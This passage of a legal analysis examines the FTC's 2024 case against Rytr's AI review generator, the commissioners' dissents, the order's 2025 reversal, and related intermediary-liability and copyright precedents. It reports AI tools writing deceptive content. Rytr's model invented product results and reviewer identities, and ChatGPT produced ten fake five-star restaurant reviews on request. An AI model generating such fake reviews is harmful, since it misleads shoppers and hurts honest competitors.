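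CyberSpy settled the case without admitting a violation. The *Stipulated Final Order for Permanent Injunction* (2010) let the company keep selling RemoteSpy but barred it from suggesting that customers install it secretly. The program had to display a notice and obtain consent before installation. A buyer could switch off the notice only by entering the computer's administrator credentials, which the software had to verify. Like the injunction against Qchex, the order made the company check whether the customer had a right to do what the product allowed, which was practical because software can verify a password.

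### Ratings from customers who were still waiting for the product

In November 2024, six weeks after the Rytr complaint, all five commissioners voted to bring and settle a case against Sitejabber, a review website with profile pages for more than 130,000 businesses. Sitejabber surveyed its clients' customers on the order confirmation page, before they had received anything, and published the answers as reviews. One customer wrote that ordering and payment had been easy, and "lets see how delivery and the product fares".

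The first count concerned Sitejabber's own website. According to the complaint, *In the Matter of GGL Projects, Inc.*, an online furniture retailer's page there showed 83,153 reviews averaging 4.72 stars, but without the surveys it would have shown 1,443 reviews averaging 2.19. This was ordinary direct deception, since Sitejabber had told the public that the ratings showed most customers were satisfied with their purchases.

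The means and instrumentalities count concerned a different survey, which asked customers why they had chosen a product and invited them to rate it out of five stars. Sitejabber supplied clients with a widget, a small program that displayed the answers as product ratings on the clients' own web pages.

Ferguson and Holyoak, the dissenters in Rytr, both supported this count. In his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson said that supplying a product with potential unlawful uses violates Section 5 in only three situations, any one of which is enough: the product has no more than a minimal lawful use, the supplier's purpose is to facilitate the violation, or the supplier knows or has reason to know that the particular customer will use it unlawfully. He thought that Rytr's tool met none of these conditions and Sitejabber's widget met all three. He inferred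 Sitejabber's knowledge from the widget's lack of any lawful use, and one could infer Devumi's knowledge in the same way. Qchex is harder to fit into his test, because its service had lawful uses and it mostly knew about its customers as a group. But the Ninth Circuit decided that case under the unfairness standard, which Ferguson's test does not address.

Holyoak reached the same result by asking who had committed the deception. Her *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) cites Swindle's dissent in *Shell* and describes means and instrumentalities as direct liability for a company that itself engages in deception. Sitejabber had collected comments about one thing and displayed them as ratings of another, and nothing suggested that its clients could change what the widget showed. Holyoak counted the clients among those harmed, whereas Ferguson wrote that Sitejabber was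 helping them to deceive.

Holyoak's reasoning is the more useful of the two for software that turns a customer's material into something new. She saw nothing inherently deceptive in a review product "where the output accurately reflects the input", and she called Rytr's tool neutral. The dog shampoo review is a poor example of such accuracy because it included invented details. Holyoak seems to have distinguished Rytr from Sitejabber because Rytr's users, unlike Sitejabber's clients, could change the words before anyone else read them.

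## The case against Rytr, the fake-review generator

Rytr sold an AI "writing assistant" with 43 "use cases", each a form for a particular kind of text, such as an email, a blog post or a story plot. From April 2021, one of them was "Testimonial & Review". According to the FTC's complaint, anyone could use all 43 forms for free, up to a character limit. Subscribers could generate 100,000 characters for $9 a month, or an unlimited number for $29. Rytr earned $3.8 million between June 2022 and May 2023.

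To get a review, the user chose a language and a tone, such as "critical", "convincing", "worried" or "funny". The user then typed a few keywords, a phrase or a title, set a level of "creativity" and asked for up to three versions. The user had to copy the result and paste it into a review site, because Rytr did not post it anywhere. Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group that supported the case, pointed out that users did not have to enter anything about their experience of the product.

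### What Rytr added to "dog shampoo"

The dog shampoo request was two short phrases, so the model supplied almost everything in the four-sentence draft. The FTC did not say which tone or level of creativity the user had chosen.

| Detail in the draft | Did the user supply it? | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| The product is for dogs | Yes | Fact about the product |
| The reviewer owns a dog | No | A safe guess, if the reviewer is honest |
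| The reviewer is thrilled | Not in the typed words, though the tone setting may have called for it | Opinion |
| The dog is male | No | Personal detail that makes the reviewer sound real |
| The dog smells better than ever | No | Claimed result |
| The dog sheds less | No | Claimed result |
| The dog's coat is shinier than ever | No | Claimed result |
| The shampoo is easy to use and smells nice | No | Experience of using it |
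| Everyone should try it | No | Recommendation |

An honest owner could probably leave some of these details in the review unchanged. The claims about shedding and a shiny coat are more serious because they describe what the shampoo does, and a buyer might well choose it for those reasons. The model had no information about which shampoo it was describing.

In another example, the user entered "this roofing company near me" and "called them for roof inspection", which sounds like one phone call. The model wrote the review in the voice of a roofer who had used the company for over two years. Homeowners would reasonably give more weight to a roofer's opinion, so the invented occupation could mislead them more than any detail about the dog. For a replica Gucci bag, the model supplied a capacity of eight litres.

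The FTC concluded from examples like these that the reviews "would almost certainly be false" for anyone who copied and published them. That conclusion is fair for text that users publish unchanged.

### Thousands of reviews from one account

Rytr's own records showed that 630 subscribers had each generated more than 100 reviews, 114 had each generated more than 1,000, and 24 had each generated more than 10,000. Even if the larger groups include the smaller ones, these subscribers generated more than 380,000 reviews in total.

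One subscriber generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of about one every 68 seconds. At $29 for the month, each review would have cost less than a tenth of a cent. Another generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. A third generated hundreds for garage door repair companies in thirteen cities, from Seattle to Paramus, and hundreds more for generic subjects such as "this garage door repair company". The clearest sign of intent to deceive came from a subscriber whose business email address matched the name of the business under review.

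It is hard to think of an honest reason for needing 83,000 reviews of moving companies. But these accounts were a small part of Rytr's business. To earn $3.8 million in a year from subscriptions alone, Rytr would have needed almost 11,000 subscribers paying the highest monthly price all year, and more if some paid less. The company claimed on its website to have over eight million users. The FTC did not say how many people had used the review form once or twice, or what they had done with the results.

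### The two counts

The first count charged Rytr under the means and instrumentalities doctrine. With its unstated legal premises added, the argument runs as follows:

1. Publishing a review that describes an experience the reviewer never had is a deceptive practice.
2. Rytr's service generated reviews with specific, often material details that had no relation to what the user had entered.
3. A user who published one would therefore almost certainly publish something false.
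4. Rytr furnished this service to its subscribers, some of whom generated reviews by the thousand.
5. Anyone who furnishes others with the means to deceive the public violates Section 5.

In this count, the FTC relied on the broadest reading of the old cases, which does not require knowledge, and did not allege that Rytr knew what its customers were doing. Apart from that legal premise, the weak point in the FTC's argument is the assumption, in the third step, that users did not correct the drafts.

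The second count, for an unfair practice, needed more facts:

1. The service could quickly generate an unlimited number of detailed, genuine-sounding reviews from very little input.
2. Its "likely only use" was therefore to help subscribers post fake reviews, and it had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use". (De minimis means too small to matter.)
3. Fake reviews lead consumers to waste money on things they would not otherwise have bought, and honest competitors lose sales.
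4. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid this, because they cannot tell a generated review from a real one.
5. The public gets no legitimate benefit that could outweigh the harm.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which the FTC inferred from the tool's features and from its heaviest users. It offered no customer survey or estimate of honest use. The fifth premise adds little, since the FTC supported it by saying that nobody benefits from a service that generates "an unlimited number of false reviews". That assumes the reviews were false for the people who used them, which was the point in dispute.

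The first count refers back only to paragraphs 4 to 13 of the complaint, but the allegation about legitimate use is in paragraph 14, so formally it supports only the unfairness count. In the punchboard cases, a blank board was a means of breaking the law because of its main use. The FTC therefore left its best link to those cases out of the count that depended on them.

The FTC did not allege that anyone had published a review generated by Rytr. It had only drafts, whereas against Qchex it had victims and their complaints. Consumer Reports (2024), a product-testing organisation that filed the fullest public defence of the case, answered that the law also covers practices that are likely to cause injury. That is correct, but the FTC then has to infer that likelihood from the tool's design and how people used it. The inference that some reviews reached the public is strong for the subscriber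 who generated thousands, apparently about their own business, but little more than a guess for someone who generated two.

### Can readers spot AI-written reviews, and how common are they?

Research published since the complaint supports the FTC's claim that consumers can't protect themselves. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, showed 288 UK adults 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. Half were real Amazon reviews, and OpenAI's o1 model had written the rest. The participants judged 50.8% of the reviews correctly, about the same as chance, and caught only 35.8% of the fakes. People who felt more confident were no more accurate. None of the seven leading AI models tested from early 2025 judged more than 50% correctly, and on average they caught about 9% of the fakes.

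The test was harder than real shopping in some ways. Participants saw one review at a time, without the reviewer's history or the product's other reviews, and the researchers had instructed o1 to imitate human reviewers closely. Rytr's drafts from 2021 to 2023 may have been easier to spot than o1's. Still, a shopper who has to investigate each reviewer's history hardly has an easy way to avoid the harm.

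Nobody has a reliable figure for how many AI-written fake reviews reach the public. Consumer Reports cited two studies of fake reviews in general, which estimated that 39% and about 30% of all reviews were fake. Meng and colleagues cited a 2023 UK government study that found at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms were likely fake. People write many fake reviews themselves. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, described sellers who openly recruit reviewers on Facebook by offering free products or commissions, and specialised websites that coordinate people or bots. These sellers need accounts that a platform will accept, which a text generator doesn't provide.

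The best recent attempt to detect AI's contribution is an indirect test in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026), which uses 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. It compares reviews from the week before and the week after each of ten dates on which OpenAI cut its prices or released a model. Verified reviews are harder to fake because Trustpilot links them to a confirmed purchase or experience. If people were using the cheaper or better models to write fake reviews, the unverified reviews should have changed more than the verified ones.

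Relative to verified reviews, the one-star share of unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points and the five-star share fell by 0.46 points. The shift was small, and the Rytr complaint would not lead one to expect its direction. New models accounted for it, but price cuts did not. Lerman and colleagues suggest that companies may be using AI more to attack competitors than to praise themselves. They also say that Trustpilot, which removes about 6% of reviews as fake, may be better at catching flattering fakes.

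The study's method cannot rule out a more innocent explanation. Customers with real grievances may also have used the new models to help write their reviews, and if those customers were less likely to have verified accounts, the numbers would look much the same. The study did not identify any particular review as AI-written, and it could not estimate how common such reviews are overall. It also did not detect an increase in the total number of reviews. There is still no direct evidence for the FTC's prediction that Rytr's service would "pollute the marketplace with a glut of fake reviews".

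### The argument for holding Rytr liable

FTC staff had signalled this approach eighteen months before the complaint, in a March 2023 blog post titled *Chatbots, deepfakes, and voice clones*. They wrote that Section 5 can apply to anyone who makes or sells a tool that is "effectively designed to deceive", even if deception is not its intended or only purpose. They listed fake consumer reviews among the likely misuses of chatbots, and told companies to build safeguards into their products because warning customers against misuse was "hardly sufficient to deter bad actors". The law firm Holland & Knight advised in *The FTC Is Regulating AI* (2023) that the agency might have a strong basis for acting against such tools.

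The standard in this staff post resembles the test of design and main use from *Peerless*, the punchboard case, though a staff post is not law. The court in *Peerless* had testimony from customers, while the FTC had only Rytr's records.

The FTC explained its reasoning more clearly in its letters to commenters than in its *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), which mostly restates the complaint. It replied to eight people and organisations, four of them critics. One critic was the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, whose *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) called the case a harmful extension of liability to "multi-use tools" that nobody had designed or intended for deception. The FTC (2024) replied that the case was "narrowly focused on the facts" and that it had not concluded that every company offering to generate reviews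 was breaking the law. The facts that mattered were that this service needed almost no input, had no limit on output, and had subscribers who had used it to generate reviews in bulk.

This argument is better than the complaint's flat statement about legitimate use. A person who wants thousands of reviews, each with invented details, is very unlikely to be correcting them all from memory. Either feature could be innocent by itself, since a first draft can contain guesses for the user to correct, and an unlimited plan suits someone who writes a lot of blog posts.

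Truth in Advertising argued that consumers have no financial reason to buy a tool for writing their own honest reviews, whereas a dishonest company can profit a great deal from fake ones. It added that Rytr seemed to market its service to companies, marketers and entrepreneurs, who are more likely to be reviewed than to write reviews. The point about marketing is good, but the one about price is weaker because nobody had to buy the review form separately. It came with the other 42 forms, even in the free version.

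Consumer Reports criticized the tool's design, arguing that an honest user would have to replace most of the invented details with their own, so the draft would save very little work. An archived page from Rytr's website advertised "candid testimonials and reviews" in four easy steps, none of which was editing. Consumer Reports thought that Rytr should at least have limited the number of reviews each user could generate for the same product. Such a limit would have cost little and hardly affected honest customers.

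Consumer Reports overstated its case when it wrote that customers could not add their own details or anecdotes. According to the complaint, they could enter keywords and phrases. Someone whose dog really had stopped shedding could apparently have typed that in, though the model would probably still have invented the rest of the review.

Consumer Reports also considered general-purpose models, which the FTC had not. It asked ChatGPT for ten fake five-star reviews of a restaurant in Washington, and ChatGPT wrote them, praising particular dishes. Consumer Reports nevertheless thought the unfairness test would give a different result for ChatGPT, because anticipating every misuse of a system that answers any kind of request would cost OpenAI much more, and restrictions could block valuable uses that Rytr's narrow form never had. It still saw "a strong case" that OpenAI should take some measures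 against requests for fake reviews.

The restaurant request was easy to judge because it contained the word "fake", and refusing it would turn away hardly any honest reviewers. A request to ChatGPT for a review of "dog shampoo" doesn't show whether the user intends to deceive. Consumer Reports called the balance for a general model "a complex question" and did not say what the model should do.

### A twenty-year ban

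The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on December 16, 2024, barred Rytr from advertising or selling any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating consumer reviews or testimonials. Rytr did not have to pay anything. It had withdrawn the review form before the FTC announced the case. The company had to file a sworn report after a year and keep records of its compliance, and FTC staff could pose as customers to check on it.

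The ban depended on what a service was for and how Rytr promoted it, not on what the underlying model could write. Rytr kept its other 42 forms, and a user could presumably still have got a dog shampoo review by asking for one through the blog form. The Consumer Federation of America and two other groups asked the FTC to also make Rytr restrict output when a prompt was clearly written for generating reviews in bulk. The FTC answered that the ban was broad enough, so it never had to say which requests a writing tool should refuse. Providers of general-purpose models would have found that guidance the most useful part of the case.

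The ban on Rytr went further than the FTC's reasoning. The order would have prohibited even a review-writing tool that asked for the buyer's own observations, added nothing to them and stopped after a few drafts, although such a tool would have had none of the faults the complaint alleged.

The order was due to last until December 2044, or longer if the FTC went to court over a violation. The FTC set it aside on December 22, 2025, after a year and six days.

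## The commissioners' dissents and the reversal of the Rytr order

The FTC reversed its order against Rytr in December 2025, largely for reasons that two commissioners had given in dissents published fifteen months earlier, on the day of the complaint. Andrew Ferguson wrote mainly about the means and instrumentalities count, and Melissa Holyoak mainly about the unfairness count. Each joined the other's dissent.

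### Ferguson's dissent: Rytr had not deceived anyone

Ferguson pointed out that the FTC had accused Rytr only of supplying the means for others to mislead people, not of misleading anyone itself. As he read the precedents, the agency had traditionally brought such charges only against suppliers of products with no honest use and those who passed on false marketing claims. Rytr fitted neither description, because a consumer could use its review form to draft an honest review.

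If supplying a product that someone could use dishonestly were enough to violate Section 5, he argued, the makers of pencils, paper, printers, word processors and billboards would all be violating it. He did not believe Congress had meant to forbid so much innocent business. He found the same limit in *Sony*, the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on video recorders, and in patent law, which lets a company sell an unpatented part with lawful uses even if some buyers will use it to infringe. He quoted the Supreme Court's warning in a 1912 patent case that a stricter rule would "block the wheels of commerce".

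This is why, when a product has both legitimate and deceptive uses, Ferguson would require that the supplier knew or had reason to know what the particular customer planned to do with it. He relied on *Waltham Watch* and *Shell Oil*, and on the FTC's own decision earlier in 2024 to add a similar condition to a proposed rule on impersonation.

The majority answered the pencil argument by saying that Rytr's review form had "no or de minimis" legitimate use. Ferguson conceded that if this were true, he "might agree" with the decision to file the complaint, so much of his disagreement with the majority was about a fact. He thought they had simply asserted it, and he found it implausible because they could not point to a single false review from Rytr published anywhere. He also thought the form had an obvious honest use, since writing something short and thoughtful is hard and a first draft makes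 it easier.

The lack of a published example is weaker evidence than he suggested, because a review doesn't show which tool generated it. But the FTC quoted some drafts in its complaint and could have searched review sites for the same sentences, and it reported no results from any such search.

### Is a review generator like a pencil?

The pencil comparison works well against the first count, in which the FTC alleged neither the tool's main use nor Rytr's knowledge. Consumer Reports replied that the case was always about what the tool's design made overwhelmingly likely, not what the tool could do. That is a fair description of the unfairness count, in which the FTC did allege a likely use.

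The comparison to a pencil is less convincing as a description of the product. Someone who writes in pencil that a shampoo reduced shedding has to think of the claim first. Rytr's user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the model added the claim about shedding. Unlike a pencil, Rytr also affected whether the text was true, because its draft was likely to be false unless the user corrected it.

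Ferguson made a better comparison when he wrote that people can use an AI draft much as they use a human's. Suppose a freelance copywriter receives the same two phrases and makes up an owner, a dog and a shinier coat. An honest client could correct the draft, and few people would blame the copywriter for guessing. But a copywriter who had written thousands of such drafts for one client could hardly claim to be a mere tool, like a pencil. That copywriter would have noticed what was going on, however, and the FTC did not allege that anyone at Rytr had.

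Invented details are also what many users want from a writing tool. Rytr's "Story Plot" form would have been useless without them. SIIA, the software trade group, asked what separated the review form from the email form, since a user could get a fictitious review from either. One answer is that a review is supposed to report the writer's own experience, so a company that builds a form for reviews can be expected to ask what that experience was. This answer works for a purpose-built feature but not for a general chat window, which has no separate forms.

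### Did Rytr have reason to know?

Consumer Reports argued that Rytr met even Ferguson's standard for liability, because the company's records showed thousands of reviews from single accounts and it must have understood that its product invented anecdotes.

The invented details show that Rytr had reason to know its drafts needed correcting, but they aren't evidence about any particular customer, because the honest dog owner got them too. The volume of reviews is evidence about the customer. On Ferguson's definition, Rytr plausibly had reason to know the intentions of the subscriber with 83,000 reviews and of the one who was apparently reviewing their own business.

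That would have supported a much narrower case than the one the FTC brought. A company that learns something about a few accounts has a reason to close or limit them, but not necessarily to withdraw the form from everyone else. The FTC also did not say when Rytr should have noticed. A punchboard maker decides once, when it ships the board, but a hosted service supplies its product again with every request. Rytr might have had no reason to suspect a customer who had generated ten reviews, but good reason by the time that customer had generated ten thousand.

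Ferguson was inconsistent about what a supplier must know to be liable. In the middle of his dissent, he wrote that a supplier is liable only if it knows "or has reason to know" that the customer will break the law. Two pages later, he concluded that the government must at least show that the defendant "knew that he was participating" in someone else's violation. The table applies both versions to Rytr.

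| Facts | If reason to know is enough | If Rytr must have known |
|---|---|---|
| A new user asks once for a review of "dog shampoo" | Not liable | Not liable |
| An account generates 83,000 reviews and no employee looks at the records | Probably liable if it keeps serving the account | Not liable, unless the company deliberately avoided looking |
| An employee sees thousands of reviews that a subscriber has apparently generated for their own business, and Rytr keeps serving the account | Liable | Probably liable, if the subscriber has posted any of them |

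The stricter version would reward a company for not reading its logs. It would also make the FTC wait until a deception had begun, because nobody can participate in one before then. The looser version concerns what a customer will do, so the FTC could act earlier.

Ferguson's authorities support both sides. The formula in *Shell* covers a supplier with "reason to expect" deception. But he also cited a 2016 appeals court decision against LeadClick, which ran a network of online advertisers. Under that decision, a company is liable for its affiliates' deception only if it actually knows of the deception and either takes part in it or has the authority to control it and lets it continue.

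He may have been summarising loosely. He used "reason to know" again two months later in the Sitejabber case, and the FTC used the same words when it set the Rytr order aside. Consumer Reports took him to be demanding actual knowledge and replied that reason to know was sufficient, a standard he had already accepted. They disagreed about whether Rytr's records were enough to meet it.

### The First Amendment

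Ferguson's last objection was constitutional. He argued that Rytr's product "helps people speak, quite literally", and that the First Amendment limits the government's power over the things people need to speak. He cited Supreme Court decisions that struck down taxes on paper and ink and on advertisements in large newspapers. Under the majority's theory, he wrote, the FTC could ban Microsoft Word because someone might write a fake review with it, or Adobe Photoshop because someone had faked a celebrity endorsement.

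Consumer Reports answered that nobody has a First Amendment right to deceive consumers, and that laws against fraud have long been an accepted restriction on speech. This defeats a First Amendment objection from someone who posts a false review, but it defeats one from the toolmaker only if hardly anyone used the tool honestly. If a fair number of people were writing about products they had really bought, the ban took a drafting aid away from people whose speech the Constitution protects. The constitutional and statutory arguments therefore both depend on how many people used the tool honestly, which is disputed.

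The burden on honest speech was not very heavy, though, because Rytr's customers kept 42 other forms and could write reviews with many other programs. A court would probably have wanted to know how much honest speech the order prevented, but neither side had figures.

The FTC has since faced a First Amendment objection to its proposed policy statement on the accuracy of AI models. In July 2026, the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) asked the agency to withdraw it. They accepted that the FTC can police AI companies' marketing claims. But they argued that a developer's choices in training a model are protected expression, that the model's outputs are protected too, and that users have a separate right to receive them. They compared the proposal to a federal agency ordering newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer.

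This argument is broader than that of Ferguson, who defended Rytr as a tool for its users' speech. It might also be risky for a provider accused of supplying fake reviews, because claiming the outputs as its own expression makes it harder to argue that any false statement in them is the user's alone.

### Holyoak's dissent: drafts, harm and benefits

Holyoak thought the FTC had treated drafts as published reviews by assuming that users posted whatever Rytr produced without checking it. She found this implausible because Rytr offered up to three versions at a time, and users would have little reason to compare versions if the company expected them to post the text unchecked. The feature is weak evidence either way, since it is equally convenient for someone who wants to post three fake reviews.

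Consumer Reports replied that Rytr did not appear to have described its output as a draft or warned customers to check it. The complaint also did not make clear whether people could edit a review on Rytr's own site. These are good criticisms of Rytr's design, but they don't show what customers did after copying the text.

Holyoak also wrote that the FTC had not concretely alleged that any draft was itself false. She was right about most of the examples, because their truth depended on the user's circumstances, such as whether the dog did shed less. The draft about the replica handbag is harder to defend. The user had typed "GG Canvas Messenger Bag", and the draft praised its "hard shell exterior body material", which would be an odd description of a canvas bag from any reviewer.

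Holyoak next objected that the harm was speculative. The FTC needed facts to show that harm was likely, though not that it had already happened, and Holyoak showed that its facts were incomplete. The FTC had not said how long the 630 subscribers with more than 100 reviews each took to generate them. A person who generated a hundred reviews over three years would have averaged about three a month, which is a lot for a shopper but could be innocent. The same doubt doesn't apply to the subscriber who generated 39,200 reviews in one month.

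On benefits, Holyoak gave the FTC several that it had left out:

- The tool saved time, which she called "a feature, not a bug".
- Some people would post an honest review only if they had help writing it, and other shoppers would learn from it.
- Honest businesses would gain from the additional reviews by their real customers.
- Subscribers to a bundle of more than forty forms could write as much as they liked without running into a character limit.

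All of these benefits are plausible, and the FTC had dismissed them in a sentence. But the second and third depend on users correcting the drafts, because an extra review with an invented result leaves shoppers worse informed. None of the benefits requires one account to generate 83,000 reviews of moving companies, so the cap Consumer Reports proposed would have preserved almost all of them.

Holyoak had a stronger argument against the ban, which she thought was too broad even if Rytr had broken the law. On the day it made the ban final, the FTC assured its critics that offering such a service was not in itself unlawful, which supports her view. FTC orders sometimes go beyond the original violation to prevent a repeat, but the agency didn't explain why a better-designed service would have been dangerous.

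Holyoak's remaining argument was that any misrepresentation in a posted review was the user's, because the user had made the choices behind it. The complaint's examples cast doubt on whether users always chose to make the review favourable. The input "called them for roof inspection" included no request for praise, yet the draft was full of it. The user may have picked a flattering tone, but the FTC did not report which tones users had selected. Nor did any user choose to be described as a roofer. The decision to post, however, was the user's alone.

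### The order of December 22, 2025

President Trump's *AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, directed the FTC to review all its final orders and to seek to modify or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The Rytr order was the first the FTC withdrew under that instruction, according to *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy.

The FTC would normally have had to order Rytr to show cause within thirty days why the agency should not make the change. It skipped this step because Rytr had agreed. Ferguson, by then the chairman, and Meador approved the change 2-0.

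In the order, the FTC listed "at least three" situations in which the means and instrumentalities doctrine may apply and gave reasons, some stronger than others, why Rytr was in none of them.

*Deceptive marketing material.* A supplier can be liable if it gives sellers deceptive material that they use on consumers, as Regina did with its price lists. The FTC found no allegation in the complaint that Rytr itself had created such material, only that customers might have used its tool to do so. Yet the FTC had alleged in the complaint's unfairness count that Rytr "created false and deceptive written content for consumer reviews". The FTC could reasonably have replied that a draft is not yet marketing material, or that the customer is the one who turns it into a claim, but it made neither argument. It was right that the complaint included no review that anyone had used.

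The FTC thought it "plainly wrong" to call a product inherently deceptive if it has a legitimate use that helps consumers. It said the complaint itself acknowledged such a use, "creating an editable first draft of a review", and cited paragraph 7. That paragraph alleges only that Rytr's service produces "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort", which would describe convincing fake reviews equally well. It does not mention editing or drafts.

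The FTC's legal standard is also more generous to suppliers than the standard in the old cases. The FTC cited *Gellman*, which followed the main-use test in *Peerless*. Under the 2025 order, one real honest use seems to be enough to avoid liability. That is a sensible rule for a general writing tool, but the FTC did not acknowledge the change.

The FTC accepted that a supplier is liable if it knows or has reason to know that the customer will use the product to violate Section 5. It wrote that the usage records were "the closest the Complaint comes" to this, but the complaint never alleged that Rytr had actual or constructive knowledge that anyone had used the reviews unlawfully or even published them. This is the FTC's best argument. However, the missing allegation would have been easy to write, and the FTC did not discuss in its order whether the account that matched its subscriber's business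 could have supported it.

The FTC's reasoning on unfairness mostly repeated Holyoak's dissent. It said the complaint had not shown a likelihood of substantial injury and had no empirical evidence that the tool lacked honest uses. The agency did not mention *Neovi*, the check-printing case, though it could have distinguished it easily enough. A future plaintiff would still cite that appeals court decision first, and the order does not help a defendant answer it.

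The AI Action Plan explains why the FTC reopened the case, but it added very little to the reasoning. The agency argued that an order without a legal violation behind it cannot benefit the public, so any burden it places on innovation is undue. That conclusion would not persuade someone who thought Rytr had broken the law. The FTC also did not estimate the burden, which can't have been very large for a company that had already withdrawn the form and kept all its others.

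### Reactions to the reversal

Critics saw the decision as a favour to the industry. In the *CFA Statement on the FTC’s Corporate Pardon of Rytr*, Ben Winters, the Consumer Federation of America's director of AI and privacy, called it "a green light for scammers". He thought the FTC was telling Americans that deceptive content at scale was acceptable as long as a technology company produced it with AI.

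Winters's complaint overstates the effect on scammers, who remain liable for anything they post. About half an hour after announcing the reversal, the FTC announced that it had sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of its rule on consumer reviews, as the law firm Reed Smith noted in *Rewriting Rytr*. The complaint is fairer about toolmakers, because the agency had withdrawn its only order against a review generator without offering guidance on safeguards in its place.

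Defenders of the reversal thought the original case had threatened the whole industry. In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the trade group TechNet had both asked the FTC to drop it. SIIA had argued at the time that lawmakers in most places were focusing on high-risk uses of AI and on people who build tools intended to cause harm, and that no jurisdiction had effectively banned generative AI because its output could deceive someone. In the FTC's announcement of the reversal, Christopher Mufarrige, who led the agency's consumer protection work, said that condemning a technology because someone could misuse it was inconsistent with "the law and ordered liberty".

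Mufarrige answered the weakest version of the 2024 case, since the majority had relied on more than the possibility of misuse. A more convincing defence of the reversal concentrates on the missing evidence. Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position*, written about the original complaint, pointed out that the FTC usually pleads means and instrumentalities together with a charge that describes the underlying deception. The Rytr complaint had no such charge, because the FTC had no deceived consumer or published review to describe.

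Consumer Reports had offered the FTC another way to bring a case against Rytr, by comparing it to companies with poor data security. The agency has brought nearly a hundred data security cases since 2005 on the theory that a business must anticipate attacks by outsiders and take cost-effective steps against them. In 2024, for example, it acted against Verkada, a maker of security cameras, for failing to keep attackers out of customers' video feeds. Because the theory requires only cost-effective steps, it might require a cap on reviews but not perfect screening. But Verkada's customers had trusted it to protect their video, while a shopper who reads a fake review has no such relationship with Rytr. The comparison therefore supports a duty to take precautions less strongly than Consumer Reports suggested.

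### What the reversal leaves open

The three situations are not a complete list, since the FTC wrote "at least three". Reed Smith still expects the agency to be sceptical of any case outside them, and advises companies under investigation to use the list as a defence. The third situation matters most to providers of general-purpose models. The FTC rejected liability for the mere possibility of misuse but kept it for a supplier that has reason to know what a particular customer is doing, so the reversal does not permit a provider to keep serving a customer who is obviously committing fraud.

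Courts can disagree with both Commissions, and *Peerless* and *Neovi* are still good law in their circuits. States can also act under their own consumer protection laws. *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, a note from the law firm Hogan Lovells, predicted that states might bring more enforcement actions if officials wanted to make up for the change in federal priorities.

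A later Commission could return to the 2024 theory, but it would have to start a new case. Hogan Lovells counted only a handful of times in the past 25 years that the FTC had reopened a decision on its own initiative, and the agency had nearly always modified the order instead of cancelling it. That record suggested that consent orders were fairly stable. The Rytr reversal makes them less stable. To justify the reversal, the FTC relied on a 1967 ruling that reopening an order requires no stronger public interest than issuing one.

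Neither the FTC nor any state appears to have brought another case like Rytr's in 2026. The FTC's cases against AI companies have been more conventional. In March it proposed a settlement with Air AI Technologies, which it had sued the previous August, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates (March 23–April 3, 2026)* (2026). That law firm digest listed the case under advertising and marketing.

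The FTC is still interested in intermediaries between fraudsters and the public. Retail Consumer Products Law reported that in September the payment processor Humboldt Merchant Services agreed to pay $12 million and accept restrictions on which merchants it serves. That month the FTC also asked for comments on platforms' role in spreading impersonation scams. Payment processors are easier targets than toolmakers because they handle the victims' money and can see the refunds and disputes.

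Also in September, the FTC (2026) took action against Amway, one of the largest multilevel marketing companies in the United States, and two of its affiliates for unfair and deceptive practices. The doctrine is least controversial in multilevel marketing, so the case would not test the dispute over Rytr, whichever theory the FTC used.

In October, the FTC (2026) again brought a case over fake reviews, suing the alleged operators of a government impersonation scheme, whom it also accused of deceptive advertisements and misleading promises. It brought the case against the people it accused of deceiving the public, as both dissenters had said it should.

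## Video recorders, file sharing and internet access: the copyright cases

Ferguson argued that a product's honest uses should protect its supplier, and pointed to copyright law, where the Supreme Court has dealt with the same problem at greater length. People infringe a copyright when they copy, distribute or publicly perform a work without permission, unless an exception covers them. The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for someone else's infringement, so courts developed two kinds of secondary liability. Contributory infringement means helping someone else infringe. Vicarious liability falls on a company that profits from infringement it has the right and ability to stop, even if it does not know about the infringement.

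The Court's three main modern cases on contributory infringement concerned a video recorder, file-sharing software and an internet connection. All three had lawful uses, and in each case the copyright owners sued the supplier because suing its customers one by one was hopeless or unattractive.

### The Betamax

Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 over the Betamax, a home video recorder. It had its own tuner and a timer, so an owner could record one channel while watching another, or record an afternoon programme while at work. The studios wanted money from Sony and an order to stop it from making and selling the machine, but they asked for nothing from the owners.

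Sony and the studios each surveyed several hundred video recorder owners in 1978. Both surveys found that most owners mainly used the machines for what the courts called time-shifting, which meant recording a programme to watch once later and then erasing it. Many had also built up libraries of tapes. The trial court ruled for Sony, but the Ninth Circuit then ruled for the studios.

The Supreme Court nearly ruled for the studios too. Ochoa (2026) recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the justices first voted 5-4 against Sony. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor then had second thoughts, the Court heard the case again, and Justice John Paul Stevens, who had been writing the dissent, wrote the 5-4 majority opinion for Sony.

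Justice Stevens's opinion in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984) protects a company that sells copying equipment if people widely use the product for legitimate purposes. He loosened this test in the next sentence, writing that the product "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses," and in the sentence after that he asked whether the Betamax was capable of "commercially significant" lawful uses. Ochoa points out that these are three different standards. A product could be capable of a lawful use that hardly anyone makes of it. Stevens did not have to say how much lawful use was enough, because time-shifting plainly satisfied all three.

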